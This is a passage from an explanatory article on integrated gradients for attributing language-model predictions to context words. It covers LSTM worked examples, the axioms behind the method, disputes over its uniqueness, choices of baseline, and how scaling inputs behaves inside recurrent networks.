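The LSTM gave "than" a probability of 0.5307, and Sundararajan and colleagues report these scores for the four context words:

| | the | shareholders | claimed | more | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 | 0.5322 |
| Gradient at the input | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 | 0.0031 |

"More" now has by far the largest share, which fits how often "than" follows it in English. Its contribution came at smaller scales. At full strength its gradient was slightly negative, so scaling its embedding up a little further would, if anything, have lowered the probability. "Claimed" also raised the probability, while "the" and "shareholders" lowered it.

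The share of "more" is larger than the probability it helps to explain. This is possible because some shares are negative. "More" and "claimed" together add 0.8499, and the other two words subtract 0.3177. It is therefore risky to read the shares as percentages, since "more" would have 124% of the total.

Negative shares are expected when the score is a probability. All 10,000 probabilities add up to 1 at every point on the curve, so anything that raises one of them must lower others by the same total amount. The shares of "more" for all possible next words therefore add up to zero. Its share for "than" is 0.6609, so its shares for the rest of the vocabulary total −0.6609. The word "the" has a share of −0.1814 for "than" because, on balance along the path, it moved that much probability to other words. The table does not identify those words. To find them, one would have to trace them separately,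 or trace the logit difference between "than" and another particular word.

A negative share also doesn't predict the effect of deleting the word, because the share describes the word's effect while all four words are scaled up together, and deletion removes one word while the others stay at full strength. For example, deleting "the" need not raise the probability of "than" to 0.71.

The shares add up to 0.5322, which is 0.0015 more than the probability itself, 0.5307. With the exact integral, completeness would make them add up to 0.5307 minus the score at zero. That score is a probability and cannot be negative, so the exact sum cannot exceed 0.5307. Rounding four numbers to four decimals can account for at most 0.0002 of the excess, so the rest must be approximation error from the finite sum. This error is about 0.3% of the total if the score at zero was negligible, and it is too small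 to change the ranking of the words.

### The second "ual"

In the other sentence, the model gave the second "ual" a probability of only 0.0062. All the scores here are in thousandths:

| Word | Integrated gradients | Gradient at the input |
|---|---|---|
| and | 0.0707 | 0.0066 |
| N | 0.1286 | 0.0009 |
| minutes | 0.3619 | 0.0075 |
| after | 1.9796 | 0.0678 |
| the | −0.0063 | 0.0033 |
| ual | 4.1565 | 0.0474 |
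| trading | 0.2213 | 0.0184 |
| halt | −0.8501 | −0.0590 |
| came | −0.4271 | −0.0059 |
| news | 0.4401 | 0.0511 |
| that | −0.0919 | 0.0041 |
| the | 0.3042 | 0.0349 |

The first "ual" accounts for about two thirds of the total and "after" for nearly a third. The other ten words almost cancel out, since six together add 1.53 thousandths and four together subtract 1.38. The first "ual" accounts for a little over half of the sum of the positive shares alone.

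The gradients at the input did not single out the first "ual", but integrated gradients separate it clearly from the rest.

The large share of "after" is harder to understand. Sundararajan and colleagues comment only on "ual", which they call the only word that is highly predictive of the second one. "After" may have indicated the kind of sentence, or its large share may be peculiar to this network. The researchers warn more generally that when two features often occur together in the training data, a model can rely on either one, and the attributions will reflect whichever one it uses, whether or not that makes sense to a person.

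The twelve shares add up to 6.29 thousandths, which is again slightly too high to round to a probability of 0.0062. That probability is very low, though still about 62 times what "ual" would get under an even spread over the vocabulary. The shares explain why the probability was as high as 0.0062 but not why it was so low, since a context word can strongly support some other continuation with little effect on the shares for "ual".

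The researchers chose these two sentences and judge the results by whether they "seem to make sense". That is a reasonable way to introduce a method, but an explanation can match a reader's expectations without correctly describing the model. For example, a model could predict "than" for reasons that have little to do with "more". Only systematic tests can show whether the method usually finds the words a model relies on.

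### Why all the words grow together

Multiplying every embedding by the same α, as α rises from 0 to 1, moves the context in a straight line from the zero baseline to the full input. Other paths are possible, such as scaling up one word at a time. The words' shares add up to the same total on every path from the baseline to the input, but the individual shares can be very different.

If a score equals a × b and both inputs grow from 0 to 1 together, each gets half the credit. If a grows first, it gets none, because the score stays at zero while b is zero. The score then rises to 1 as b grows, so b gets all the credit. If b grows first, a gets all the credit. Lerma and Lucas draw the route the inputs take from 0 to 1 as a curve between opposite corners of a square with sides of length 1. The area under the curve is one input's share and the area above it is the other's, so the inputs get equal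 credit only if the curve splits the square evenly.

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with axioms, properties they thought an attribution method should have. They used axioms because they could think of no experimental test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the effects of an unnatural input.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
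| Sensitivity (a) | If the input differs from the baseline in one feature only, and the scores differ, that feature gets a non-zero share |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the score gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs |
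| Completeness | The shares add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline |
| Symmetry preservation | Two features that are interchangeable in the function, and equal in both input and baseline, get equal shares |

The gradient at the input fails sensitivity (a), as in the earlier example of 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2. In that example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. Integrated gradients multiply the average slope, 1/2, by the change in x, 2, and so attribute the whole rise of 1 to x.

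Implementation invariance was aimed at DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two rival methods that pass the score back through the network layer by layer under special rules. The paper describes two small networks with different inner layers:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f &= r\bigl(r(a) - 1 - r(b)\bigr),\\
g &= r\bigl(r(a-1) - r(b)\bigr),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $r(z) = \max(0, z)$. The inner parts differ when a is below 1, but both networks then output zero, so they agree on every input. For a = 3 and b = 1, both rival methods give the two networks different attributions. Integrated gradients give 1.5 to a and −0.5 to b in both cases. They use only the gradients of the overall function, and these do not depend on how someone has built it.

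All routes satisfy the first five axioms in the table, so the reason to choose the straight line is symmetry. If two features start equal and end equal, a straight line keeps them equal all the way. If they are also interchangeable in the function, their slopes match at every step, so they get equal shares of the credit. The shares can be unequal on a route where one feature is ahead of the other for a while. One can construct a score that changes only during that stretch and behaves there like the product of the two features. The feature that lags behind then gets more credit.

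### The same formula in cost sharing

Economists had used this formula for decades to divide costs. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) considered an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk and has to recover the full cost from many small users. They worked out fair charges using a concept from game theory that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley had developed, and Cornell University adopted the scheme for its internal telephone bills.

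Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, explain the resulting prices by imagining that production of all goods grows proportionally from zero to the final quantities. The price of each good is its marginal cost, meaning the cost of producing slightly more of it, averaged over this growth. If we replace quantities with embedding entries and the cost with the score, this average becomes the average interior gradient, and the requirement that prices recover the full cost becomes completeness.

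Their theorem also gives a reason for counting all values of α equally. They start from four conditions on prices:

- The prices do not depend on the units of measurement.
- Goods that play the same role in the cost have the same price, as with red and blue cars that cost the same to make.
- If the cost is a sum of parts, such as labour and materials, the price is the sum of the prices for the parts.
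- No price is negative if producing more never lowers the cost.

Every pricing rule that meets these conditions is a weighted average of marginal costs along the straight line from zero. Putting all the weight at the end of the line gives ordinary marginal-cost pricing, which corresponds to using the gradient at the input. If the prices must cover the cost exactly, the weights must be equal along the line.

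The theorem fits language models imperfectly. It assumes that quantities of goods are positive and that producing nothing costs nothing, but embedding entries can be negative, and a model still assigns probabilities when all of them are zero. The condition about goods with the same role is natural for cars but hard to interpret for two entries of an embedding, which have no common unit such as "one car".

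### The dispute over uniqueness

Besides claiming that integrated gradients satisfy the axioms, Sundararajan and colleagues argued that path methods, which add up gradients along some route, are the only methods with sensitivity (b), linearity, completeness and implementation invariance. They also argued that the straight line is the only route that preserves symmetry. Later work found a gap in each of these two uniqueness claims.

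The claim about path methods relied on a theorem from cost sharing. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as quantities grow and that no share is negative. But a network's score can fall when an input grows, and two of the four shares for "than" are negative. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed that the theorem does not apply to networks and gave counterexamples showing that the claim as stated is false.

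Their repair adds an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no input get a negative share if moving the inputs from the baseline towards their final values never lowers the score. With it, the only methods that satisfy the axioms are averages over routes on which no input ever reverses direction. This class is wider than single routes and includes the Shapley value, the best-known alternative to integrated gradients. Computing the Shapley value means switching the inputs from baseline to full strength one at a time, recording how much each adds to the score, and averaging over all possible orders.

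The two methods can give very different answers. For min(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 3, the straight line keeps b three times as large as a, so the minimum is always a, and a gets all the credit. Under the Shapley value each gets one half, because whichever input comes second raises the score from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective", but objected that the Shapley value takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, and that mixing full-strength and baseline inputs may give the network combinations very unlike its training data.

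The claim about symmetry fails for a simpler reason. The axiom applies only to features that are equal at both ends of the route. Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that follows the straight line in those cases and a curved route otherwise, so it preserves symmetry without being integrated gradients. They call the example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it. In text, the symmetry axiom hardly ever applies to the shares of actual words. An LSTM applies the same weights to every word, but its output depends on word order, so swapping two words usually changes the score.

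Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, restored the uniqueness of integrated gradients with other sets of axioms. Among methods that follow a single path along which no input reverses direction, integrated gradients is the only one that preserves symmetry and does not depend on the inputs' units. For example, converting a temperature input from Fahrenheit to Celsius does not change the shares. Independence from units makes sense for embeddings. Doubling one column of the embedding table and halving the weights that multiply it would leave the model's predictions exactly the same, so its attributions should not change either.

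Another of their results replaces symmetry with a condition on slopes. If the score never rises faster with one input than with another, the first should not get more credit per unit of change. For smooth functions, integrated gradients is again the only method that satisfies this condition along with linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom.

A third set of axioms requires each input's share to be proportional to its size when the score depends only on the sum of the inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this requirement is more natural for investors who pool their money than for the inputs of a network.

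Their last result starts from products of powers. For a score of a² × b, integrated gradients give two thirds to a and one third to b, in proportion to how many times each appears in the product. The Shapley value gives them half each. Integrated gradients again follow if one accepts the split by powers and also requires that, as polynomials approximate a function more closely, their attributions approach the function's own.

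So the method is unique only if we accept one of these longer lists of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists. Researchers in cost sharing have proved that no method has every desirable property, and other reasonable axioms might lead to a different method.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of route from the division of credit along it, which the original argument combined. They prove that once a smooth route is fixed, a short list of axioms allows only one way to divide the credit, which is to multiply each input's slope by its rate of movement and add up the products along the route. The speed of travel along the route doesn't affect the result. The route itself, including its starting point, is still open to choice. Integrated gradients remain the most widely used path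 method, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), and for text they usually start from a context in which every embedding is zero.

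## The all-zero starting point and out-of-vocabulary targets

Integrated gradients divide up the rise of the scaling curve, so they leave out any probability the predicted word already has when every context embedding is zero. This matters for the out-of-vocabulary token. Of the 20 targets that Sundararajan and colleagues plotted in 2016, it was the only one whose curve started visibly above zero. They call this an "interesting special case" but do not explain it.

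### A likely explanation

The following explanation is an inference. With all embeddings at zero, the model has no information about the context, so its prediction reflects how often each word occurs in general, and the out-of-vocabulary token occurs very often. Merity and colleagues report its share as 4.8%, which is about 45,000 of the 930,000 training words. That is 480 times the average for an entry in the 10,000-word vocabulary and places the token among the 20 or so most common entries.

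Training encourages this fallback. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) compares it to guessing the next word in an unfamiliar language, where the best strategy is to give each word a probability equal to its frequency.

Many language models also have a natural place to store the frequencies, because they add a bias to each word's logit. According to *Grounded Compositional Outputs for Adaptive Language Modeling* (2020), this bias roughly captures the logarithm of the word's frequency. Suppose it does so exactly, and the context adds nothing to the logits. If $f_w$ is the frequency of word $w$, softmax then gives

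$$
p(w) = \frac{e^{\log f_w}}{\sum_v e^{\log f_v}} = \frac{f_w}{\sum_v f_v} = f_w ,
$$

because the frequencies add up to 1. The out-of-vocabulary token would start at 0.048, and a word that makes up 0.01% of the text would start at 0.0001, which looks like zero on a plot. A real LSTM will not match this exactly, since the biases in its gates can produce a non-zero hidden state even without input.

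### Evidence that models store word frequencies

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, the same size as the medium model of Zaremba and colleagues, but trained on Wikipedia. They split each logit into contributions from particular words, the model's biases and its initial state. The model seemed to have singular verbs and masculine pronouns built into its weights as defaults. It relied strongly on the subject of a sentence to predict a plural verb, but much less to predict a singular one. So an LSTM's biases can favour certain words before any context is added, and this preference can involve grammar as well as word frequency.

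Meister and colleagues found that, early in training, transformers for translation gave nearly the same prediction in every context, and that this prediction closely matched the word frequencies of the training text. But the final layer's biases hardly moved from their initial values, so the models must have stored the frequencies elsewhere.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied GPT-2, which has no bias for individual words, and found frequency information in a bias vector that the model adds just before it computes the logits. They removed this vector and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 for identical distributions) between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies of its training text. In the smallest GPT-2, the divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83, as rare words became more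 probable and common words less so. In the two largest versions, it rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, so this vector matters much less there.

Further training can also change the stored frequencies. After Kobayashi and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between the preferences in its bias vector and word frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. So the same word could start at a different height on the scaling curve after such training.

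All three groups ran their models on ordinary text, so their results support the explanation only indirectly. An easy direct test would be to set the embeddings of a context to zero and compare the model's 10,000 probabilities with the word counts in the Penn Treebank. If the explanation is right, very common words such as "the" should also start well above zero.

### Probability that belongs to no word

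Suppose, for example, that the model gives the out-of-vocabulary token a probability of 0.05 when the context words' embeddings are all zero and 0.08 when they are at full strength. By completeness, the shares of the context words add up to 0.03. The other 0.05 is not attributed to any word, because the model assigns it even when the embeddings are zero.

Suppose also that one context word has a share of 0.04 and the other words together have −0.01. Dividing by the sum of the shares gives that word 133% of the credit. Dividing by the probability gives it 50%, the starting score 62.5%, and the other words −12.5%. The second calculation gives a better idea of why the model predicted the token, since most of its probability was present at the starting point.

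A context can also lower the probability of a common word. If the probability of "the" starts at 0.05 and ends at 0.02, the earlier words' shares add up to −0.03, even though 0.02 is 200 times the probability under a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues advised users to check that the score at the baseline is near zero, so that the shares can be read as a division of the whole score. An out-of-vocabulary target is likely to fail this check. Switching to a baseline that gives the token almost no probability can make matters worse. For example, a context that makes "than" nearly certain leaves almost no probability for any other word, but with that context as the baseline, the shares would partly describe it. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar warning about images. A tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture of a microscope can produce an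 image that scores zero for "elephant", but this image would be a poor baseline because the attributions could reflect the altered picture.

The simplest remedy is to report the baseline score next to the shares. In the invented example, a reader would then see 0.05 from the model without context, 0.04 from one word and −0.01 from the others combined, for a total of 0.08.

Using the log-probability gives the starting score a different role. The shares then add up to

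$$
\log p_1 - \log p_0 = \log \frac{p_1}{p_0},
$$

where $p_0$ is the probability at zero and $p_1$ the probability at full strength. If $p_0$ is close to the word's frequency, this sum measures how many times more likely the context made the word than its frequency alone would suggest. The rise from 0.05 to 0.08 gives log 1.6, or about 0.47. A rare word that rises from 0.0001 to 0.08 gets log 800, or about 6.7. On the probability scale, the second rise is less than three times the first, but on the log scale it is about 14 times as large.

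### One target for thousands of words

The out-of-vocabulary token has a second problem, which a better baseline cannot fix. It stands for thousands of different words, including surnames, place names and technical terms. If the original article had a rare surname where the token appears, the attribution can explain why the model predicted some rare word there, but not why it would predict that surname, because the model has no separate probability for it.

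Merging rare words into one token can also hide opposite effects. If a larger model gave every rare word its own probability, the merged token's probability would be the sum of these. Because integrated gradients are linear, each context word's share for the merged token would also be the sum of its shares for the separate words. For example, if "mr" added 0.04 to the total probability of rare surnames and subtracted 0.01 from that of rare verbs, its share for the merged token would be 0.03, which doesn't show the decrease for verbs.

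Out-of-vocabulary words in the context are merged in the same way. If these tokens were spread evenly through the text, about 39% of ten-word contexts would contain at least one. They all have the same embedding, so the share of such a token measures the effect of seeing some rare word in that position, regardless of which word it was.

A larger vocabulary reduces the problem. In the two WikiText collections, which Merity and colleagues built from Wikipedia articles, the out-of-vocabulary token makes up 2.6% of the text with a vocabulary of about 33,000 words and 0.4% with about 268,000. Subword tokens reduce the problem further, because they let one trace a rare surname itself, piece by piece.

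Subword tokens do not remove the effect of frequency, however. GPT-2 uses subword tokens, and its bias vector still favours common ones, so even in a modern model a comma or "the" can have a noticeable probability at the all-zero starting point. The baseline score is therefore worth reporting whenever the target is common.

### Is a zero vector "no information"?

Changing the baseline can change the ranking of the words as well as the total attribution divided among them. For the linear score 3a + 2b with both inputs at 1, a baseline of zero attributes 3 to a and 2 to b. If the baseline for a is raised to 0.5, a is half as far from its baseline and its attribution falls to 1.5, so b ranks first. A word whose embedding equals its baseline always gets zero attribution, however much it affects the prediction.

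Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero vector for text by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so that in the limit a word of no importance would have an embedding of length zero. They report that the zero vector worked well as a baseline but give no measurements of embedding lengths. They also concede that a text of zero vectors is not a valid text, whereas a black image is a valid picture.

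Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that an all-zero vector could lie very close to the embedding of a word with a specific meaning. The distance from zero to an embedding is the embedding's length, so the nearest words are those with the shortest embeddings. If training does give unimportant words short embeddings, the words nearest zero are harmless. The objection matters only if some important words also have short embeddings, which one can check by sorting the embedding table by length.

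Setting embeddings to zero also leaves some information in place, because ten zero vectors still take up ten positions and the model processes each of them. Sundararajan and colleagues, in their translation system, left the start and end markers unchanged and set only the other tokens to zero. The markers therefore received no attribution, and the model could still tell where the sentence began and ended.

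*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the average embedding, the unknown-word vector and the mask vector as alternatives to an all-zero starting point, and many studies use the padding vector.

| Baseline for each word | What the vector is | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | It is not the embedding of any word |
| Padding | The filler that makes texts in a batch equally long | Models normally learn to ignore it, so its embedding may be arbitrary |
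| Mean | The average of all the embeddings | It usually matches no word either |
| Unknown word | The embedding of the out-of-vocabulary token | It indicates that a rare word was present |
| Mask | The embedding of a symbol that hides words during training | Many language models have no such symbol |

If the unknown-word vector replaced the all-zero starting point for the Penn Treebank LSTM, every real out-of-vocabulary token in the context would get a share of exactly zero. Although the model has processed this vector thousands of times, a context of only out-of-vocabulary tokens would also be very strange text.

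### Comparing the baselines

Enguehard compared the padding and mask tokens as baselines on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, transformers that learned language by filling in hidden words and were used here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The test hides the 20% of words with the highest attributions and measures how far the predicted class's probability falls. A larger fall suggests that the model needed those words. With integrated gradients on DistilBERT, the average fall on one set of reviews was 0.251 with the padding baseline and 0.445 with the mask baseline. On another set, the falls were 0.186 and 0.534. The mask baseline did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

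The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because Enguehard describes the test as masking words. Attributions that start from the mask token may do well partly because they measure the same change as the test.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask, but for a different reason. They measured the model's output when every word was a mask token or every word was padding:

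| Filler | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The mask passes the near-zero check for texts of 25 tokens or more and padding never does, so neither baseline is neutral for very short texts. The table also shows that the number of positions affects the output even when they contain only filler. For models such as GPT, which have no mask token, Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest zero or padding.

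Enguehard treats the padding embedding as untrained and all zeros, while Sinha Roy and Kundu suspect that training has changed it. If it has, we can't use results for padding to judge how a true zero vector would have performed.

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tested zero, padding, the mask and the mean as separate starting points. Their model, built on RoBERTa, rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They ran it on about 4,700 tweets, film-review sentences and personal stories, and tested the attributions by removing the highest-scoring words or keeping only those.

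Aghababaei and colleagues chose the all-zero baseline over the mask, padding and mean baselines. All four gave similar results, but the mask was consistently the worst by a small, statistically significant margin, and the other three were about equally good. The all-zero baseline also gave the output closest to zero at almost every text length. With the same number of steps, the mask had the smallest approximation error, and the all-zero baseline's was only slightly larger.

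These results conflict with Enguehard's, and the studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Two possible causes are the difference between hiding words and removing them, and the different tasks the models were trained for. The best baseline for one model may therefore not be the best for another. None of the three comparisons used a model that predicts the next word, so they provide little guidance for the LSTM or GPT.

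### Models that learn what a blank means

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument for the mask in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report by the company Guide Labs on its model Steerling-8B. They argue that the effect of removing a word is meaningful only if training prepared the model for inputs with missing words. Otherwise, the output shows how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar input, which may have little to do with the word's role.

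Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Training replaces a random proportion of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, with a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. It therefore learns that the mask means "no information at this position". Madsen and colleagues use the mask embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients, which they compute for a token's logit along a straight line from that baseline to the actual word's embedding. They say that models trained only to predict the next word have no such baseline, because they never learned to treat a zero vector or padding as the absence of information.

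A serious objection to the zero baseline is that training did not determine what the Penn Treebank LSTM should predict from ten zero vectors. It could plausibly fall back on word frequency, but that is not guaranteed.

Replacing words with a mask does not solve the problem for next-word models. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) measured how often replacing words produces text unlike what such a model normally handles. With masks, this happened in 0% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the setting. The paper still uses a zero vector as the baseline for integrated gradients.

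BERT is an intermediate case. Its standard training selects 15% of the tokens and masks 80% of those, so about 12% of a text is masked at a time. The mask token is therefore common in its training, but a text made up entirely of masks, which is the usual baseline, hardly ever occurs. This may be one reason the mask did not perform best in every comparison on BERT-family models. The case for a mask baseline is stronger for Steerling-8B, because its training includes fully masked text.

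Even there, the argument works better for the two ends of the path than for the middle. In training, each position holds either a mask or a real token, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as made up of states the model was trained on. Steerling-8B was not trained on a vector halfway between the mask and "more", just as the LSTM was not trained on half the embedding of "more".

A trained mask token does not remove the frequency problem either. When every token is masked, the best a model can do is predict common tokens more often than rare ones, like the reader of an unknown language that Meister and colleagues describe. This starting prediction is more trustworthy because the model was trained on masked inputs, but a common token still starts with some probability that does not come from any context word.

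## What scaling does inside a recurrent network

The LSTM never read half the embedding of "more" in training, but its equations determine exactly what it does with one. When α multiplies the embedding $x_t$, the candidate for the cell state becomes

$$
g_t = \tanh(\alpha W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g),
$$

and the three gates change in the same way, with σ in place of tanh. Only the first term contains α directly. The bias does not depend on α at all, and the previous hidden state depends on it in a complicated way, because α multiplies the earlier words too. Halving the embeddings therefore weakens the candidate, though not necessarily by half, and it also moves every gate at every step.

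### Half strength is not half the evidence

Take a network with a single unit that reads one word, starting from an empty memory. Let the input and output gates both stay at ½, and let the candidate's input be 4α. The hidden state is then

$$
h = \tfrac12 \tanh\bigl(\tfrac12 \tanh(4\alpha)\bigr).
$$

The table gives its value at four scales, along with two variants in which one of the gates responds to the word.

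| α | Both gates stay at ½ | Word opens the input gate, σ(4α − 2) | Word closes the output gate, σ(2 − 4α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

If the gates are constant, scaling a word's embedding by α = 0.5 produces 97% of the full hidden state, and α = 0.1 produces 41%. The candidate's tanh flattens well before α reaches 1, so a recurrent layer can saturate even without a softmax.

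If the word also opens the input gate, half strength produces 63% of the full value, and a tenth produces 9%. If it closes the output gate, the hidden state rises and then falls as the word is scaled up to full strength. The slope at full strength is about −0.19, so the gradient there gives the word a negative score, even though the word has raised the hidden state from 0 to 0.06. In the prediction of "than", "more" similarly had a slightly negative gradient but a large positive share. A closing gate is one possible cause.

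Scaling can also change how long the network retains information from earlier words. Suppose all biases are zero, and ignore the recurrent weights $U$. Near α = 0, every gate is then close to ½. The last word's candidate is multiplied by ½ as it enters the cell, while the candidate from nine words earlier is also multiplied by nine forget gates, for a total factor of about 0.001. If the forget gates are at 0.9 when the words are at full strength, the cell keeps 39% of what it first stored from the early word. Here the interior gradients at small α are larger for recent words because weak inputs leave the forget gates half closed. A forget-gate bias of 2.2 would keep the gate at 0.9 even without input, so the size of this effect depends on what the network has learned.

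### A network with nothing to read

At α = 0, the state of an LSTM with zero biases stays at zero if it starts there. The gates are half open, but the candidate is tanh(0) = 0, so they add nothing to the state, and the prediction comes from the output layer alone.

A trained network's biases keep changing its state even when the inputs are zero vectors. For example, if a single unit has a candidate bias of 0.5, all its gates at ½ and no recurrent weights, its cell state is 0.23, 0.35 and 0.40 after the first three zero vectors, and it approaches 0.46. Recurrent weights feed such values back into the gates and the candidate, which can make the state change far less regularly.

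Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A Recurrent Neural Network Without Chaos*, ran an LSTM with 228 units, trained on the Penn Treebank, with every input set to zero. They ran it twice, from starting states that differed by at most one ten-millionth in each number. The two runs stayed close for a while and then separated completely, showing the sensitivity to tiny differences that is characteristic of chaotic systems. Neither run settled into a repeating pattern over 1,600 steps.

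The same network behaved differently when it processed real text. Two runs that began in very different states converged after about 70 steps. By then, the text determined the network's state, and the starting state no longer had an effect.

Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, found no chaos in 300-unit networks trained on *Anna Karenina*. When they started the networks from random hidden states and ran them without input, every run settled at a single fixed point. However, they list these networks as trained without input too, whereas the Penn Treebank network was trained on words and received zeros only in the test. A network that never receives words is unlikely to develop complicated responses to them, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary language models. They also reproduced chaos with certain weights and concluded that LSTMs can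 be chaotic but are not in realistic use.

The amount of training may also matter. In *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 60-unit LSTM to classify film reviews. After each of 1,000 passes through the training data, they fed it 500 positions of review text, nudged the hidden state slightly, and continued with 1,100 zero vectors. Early in training, the nudge died out. The network first became chaotic after pass 114, when it also performed best on new reviews. With further training, it switched repeatedly between order and chaos. The 2016 and 2020 studies may therefore have tested their networks in different phases, although the studies also differed in text, network size and training method.

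*Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how to run this test on any trained LSTM. The network first reads real text, so that it reaches its usual range of states. One of two copies of the network is then nudged, and both receive zeros as input. The final distance between the copies indicates order or chaos, but it does not measure how fast they separated, because it stops growing once it is as large as the range of states the network visits. To measure the speed, the review recommends the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, an average growth rate that is negative for order and positive for chaos. The review's LSTM results come from Wei and colleagues, so they do not independently confirm that group's findings.

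For a ten-word context, chaos is probably a minor problem. The run at α = 0 contains nothing random, so a network that starts from zeros always gives the same baseline score. Chaos could still make the score change sharply for small changes in α, but this effect takes time to build up. In a two-unit LSTM with random weights that Laurent and von Brecht also studied, differences of one ten-millionth took about 50 steps to become large, which is very roughly 1.4-fold growth per step, or 25-fold in ten steps.

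Over hundreds of words, the same growth could make the low end of the scaling curve jagged and its interior gradients very large, so the sum of gradients would need many more steps to approximate the integral. The experiments compared only zeros with full-strength words, so we can't tell from them how large α must be before the text mainly determines the network's behavior. One can look for the problem by plotting the curve at closely spaced small values of α and checking whether the shares add up to its rise.

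Some recurrent designs avoid the difficulty. Laurent and von Brecht proposed a simpler gated network whose state always returns to zero when its input stops. It performed nearly as well as an LSTM of the same size, with a perplexity of 106.3 against 105.1 on the Penn Treebank test text. Its candidate has no bias or recurrent term, so a state that starts at zero stays at zero when the context is all zero vectors. The baseline prediction then depends only on the output biases, which makes it much easier to interpret than an LSTM's.

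### Credit for text outside the context

If a starting state can influence an LSTM for about 70 words, text the network processed before a ten-word context can affect its predictions. In training, Zaremba and colleagues split the text into stretches of 35 words and used the final hidden states of one stretch as the starting states of the next, so their network almost always began a stretch with some information about earlier text.

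Let $s$ stand for everything in this memory, and suppose one scales only the words $x$ of the current context. Completeness then gives

$$
\sum_w A_w = F(x, s) - F(0, s).
$$

The second term is the network's score when it starts from the remembered state and reads zeros. If earlier text has made "than" likely, the baseline includes that probability, and no word in the context gets credit for it.

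For example, suppose the full score is 0.53, the score with zero embeddings and the remembered state is 0.20, and the score with zero embeddings and an empty state is almost zero. The shares of the visible words then add up to 0.33. The other 0.20 comes from earlier words that the calculation left out, though it could be mistaken for the starting probability of a common word. The remembered state also affects the shares of the visible words, because it changes the gates they pass through.

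Resetting the state to zero removes the unexplained credit, but it may change the prediction one wanted to explain. Another option is to treat the state as an additional input and scale it together with the words. The shares then satisfy

$$
A_s + \sum_w A_w = F(x, s) - F(0, 0),
$$

where $A_s$ is the credit for all the earlier text combined. To divide $A_s$ among the earlier words, one has to include them in the context and scale their embeddings too. With real text, going back about 70 words should capture most of the effect, judging by the one network that Laurent and von Brecht tested.

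### Gradients that fade with distance

A word's gradient passes back through every later step of the network. The most direct route is through the cell state, where each step multiplies the gradient by a forget gate. If the gates are all 0.9, about 35% of the gradient remains after 10 steps and 0.003% after 100. The gradient can shrink even faster along the other routes, through the hidden states and the recurrent weights.

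In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) tested whether this hides important inputs. They generated 100-step sequences of random noise and marked the class by raising or lowering certain values within a block of steps. They compared the gradients at the input with the known position of the block, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match.

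| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | Match of its gradients | Match with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

The middle row is the most informative because the LSTM classified nearly all the sequences correctly, so it must have used the block, but its gradients did not reveal this. The first row proves little, because an LSTM that guesses almost at random has no important inputs to detect. The last column shows a modified LSTM in which every step can use all the earlier inputs directly, which gives the gradient a short path back to those inputs. Its scores are better but still low.

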